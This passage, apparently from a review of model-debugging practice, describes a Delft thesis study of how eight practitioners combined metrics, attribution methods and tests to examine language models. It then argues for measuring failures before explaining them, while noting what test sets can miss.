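Nelen's participants rated explanations but had no accuracy score to compare them with. Beekman, whose Delft thesis appeared in April 2026, gave practitioners both metrics and explanations and watched how they used them. The eight participants had one to seven years in their roles and included three machine learning engineers, a data scientist and two doctoral candidates. In sessions between October 2025 and February 2026, each spent about 30 minutes examining a model for a fictional academic search engine while thinking aloud. Four examined a model that summarised papers, and four examined one that rewrote them in simpler language.

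Beekman's toolkit offered 17 metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, as well as ten benchmarks and behavioural tests. It also had three attribution methods: SHAP, integrated gradients and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants could compare runs side by side and tag them with notes.

Seven of the eight participants began with a baseline run to see how the model did before investigating further. The thesis's discussion chapter gives the number as eight, but the results describe the remaining participant as unsure how to proceed. Five described starting with a few examples and moving to the full dataset once the outputs looked plausible. Six stated what they expected of a good output. One wanted every fact in the simplified text to come from the paper and nothing crucial to be missing, which amounts to claim precision and recall.

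All eight participants used individual samples, metrics and at least one diagnostic method before drawing conclusions. One noticed a low factual consistency score and opened that sample to find out why. Another read outputs and ran language tests, which helped raise the suspicion that the model was generally weak at understanding meaning. This participant then used SHAP, which supported the suspicion and "helped me get the confirmation that the model was not really working well". Nobody checked whether the suspicion was correct.

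Six participants needed outside help to interpret methods or metrics. They looked up definitions, asked the facilitator, or said they would consult a language model. One recognised only four of the metrics. Even after learning what a method measured, they often didn't know what to do about an unusual result, so they needed the results explained too. No participant got as far as finding a problem, changing something and testing the change.

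The study has clear limits. Beekman designed the toolkit, recruited participants through the supervising team's contacts and analysed the sessions. Participants had no training, the prototype ran one job at a time, and both models were small. The short sessions favoured early, exploratory steps, and the toolkit came with a dataset ready to run, which made a baseline the easiest place to start. Most importantly, the study had no comparison group and did not measure whether participants reached the right diagnosis. It shows the order in which eight people worked, but not whether that order gives better results.

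### Measuring first, and what a test set leaves out

The argument for measuring first is mainly practical. Suppose experts check 300 of the model's summaries and find serious errors in 45, including 30 with a wrong number. The data scientist then knows how common serious errors are and which kind to investigate. Attribution on those 30 might show that the model often takes a figure from the wrong sentence. The data scientist could then add an instruction to the prompt and check a fresh sample to see whether it worked. Someone who began by explaining randomly chosen summaries would spend most of their time on summaries without serious errors, and would have no baseline for judging a new prompt.

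Tan and colleagues followed this order in their work on benchmark failures, since they needed a known error before they could explain it. Porbeck and colleagues provide some evidence that explaining a known failure can help to fix it, at least when the same language model writes both the explanation and the repair. On 12 software bugs, each with a failing test, explanations with higher rubric scores were associated with more successful repairs. Using an explanation that scored in the lowest quarter could be worse than using none. Bugs that are easy to explain may also be easy to repair, so the quality of the explanations may not have caused the difference. Either way, a practitioner has good reason to re-run the test after every fix.

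The objection to this order is that a test set can reveal only the failures it contains. The newsgroup classifier did well on its test messages, and only an explanation exposed its shortcut. The shortcut affected correct outputs as well as wrong ones, so someone who explained only the errors could have missed it. Practitioners can address this by explaining some correct outputs too, particularly before moving a model to new data, and by building a test for anything suspicious, as in the search for abstracts on Mendelian randomisation.

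People can find what a test set omits without using explanations. At the emergency call centre that Court and colleagues visited, native speakers found the translation tool's failures by typing the kind of messages their communities send. An Arabic speaker had problems because the tool was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. An attribution display could not have revealed this until someone entered a message in dialect, and the bad translation would then have been visible without the display.
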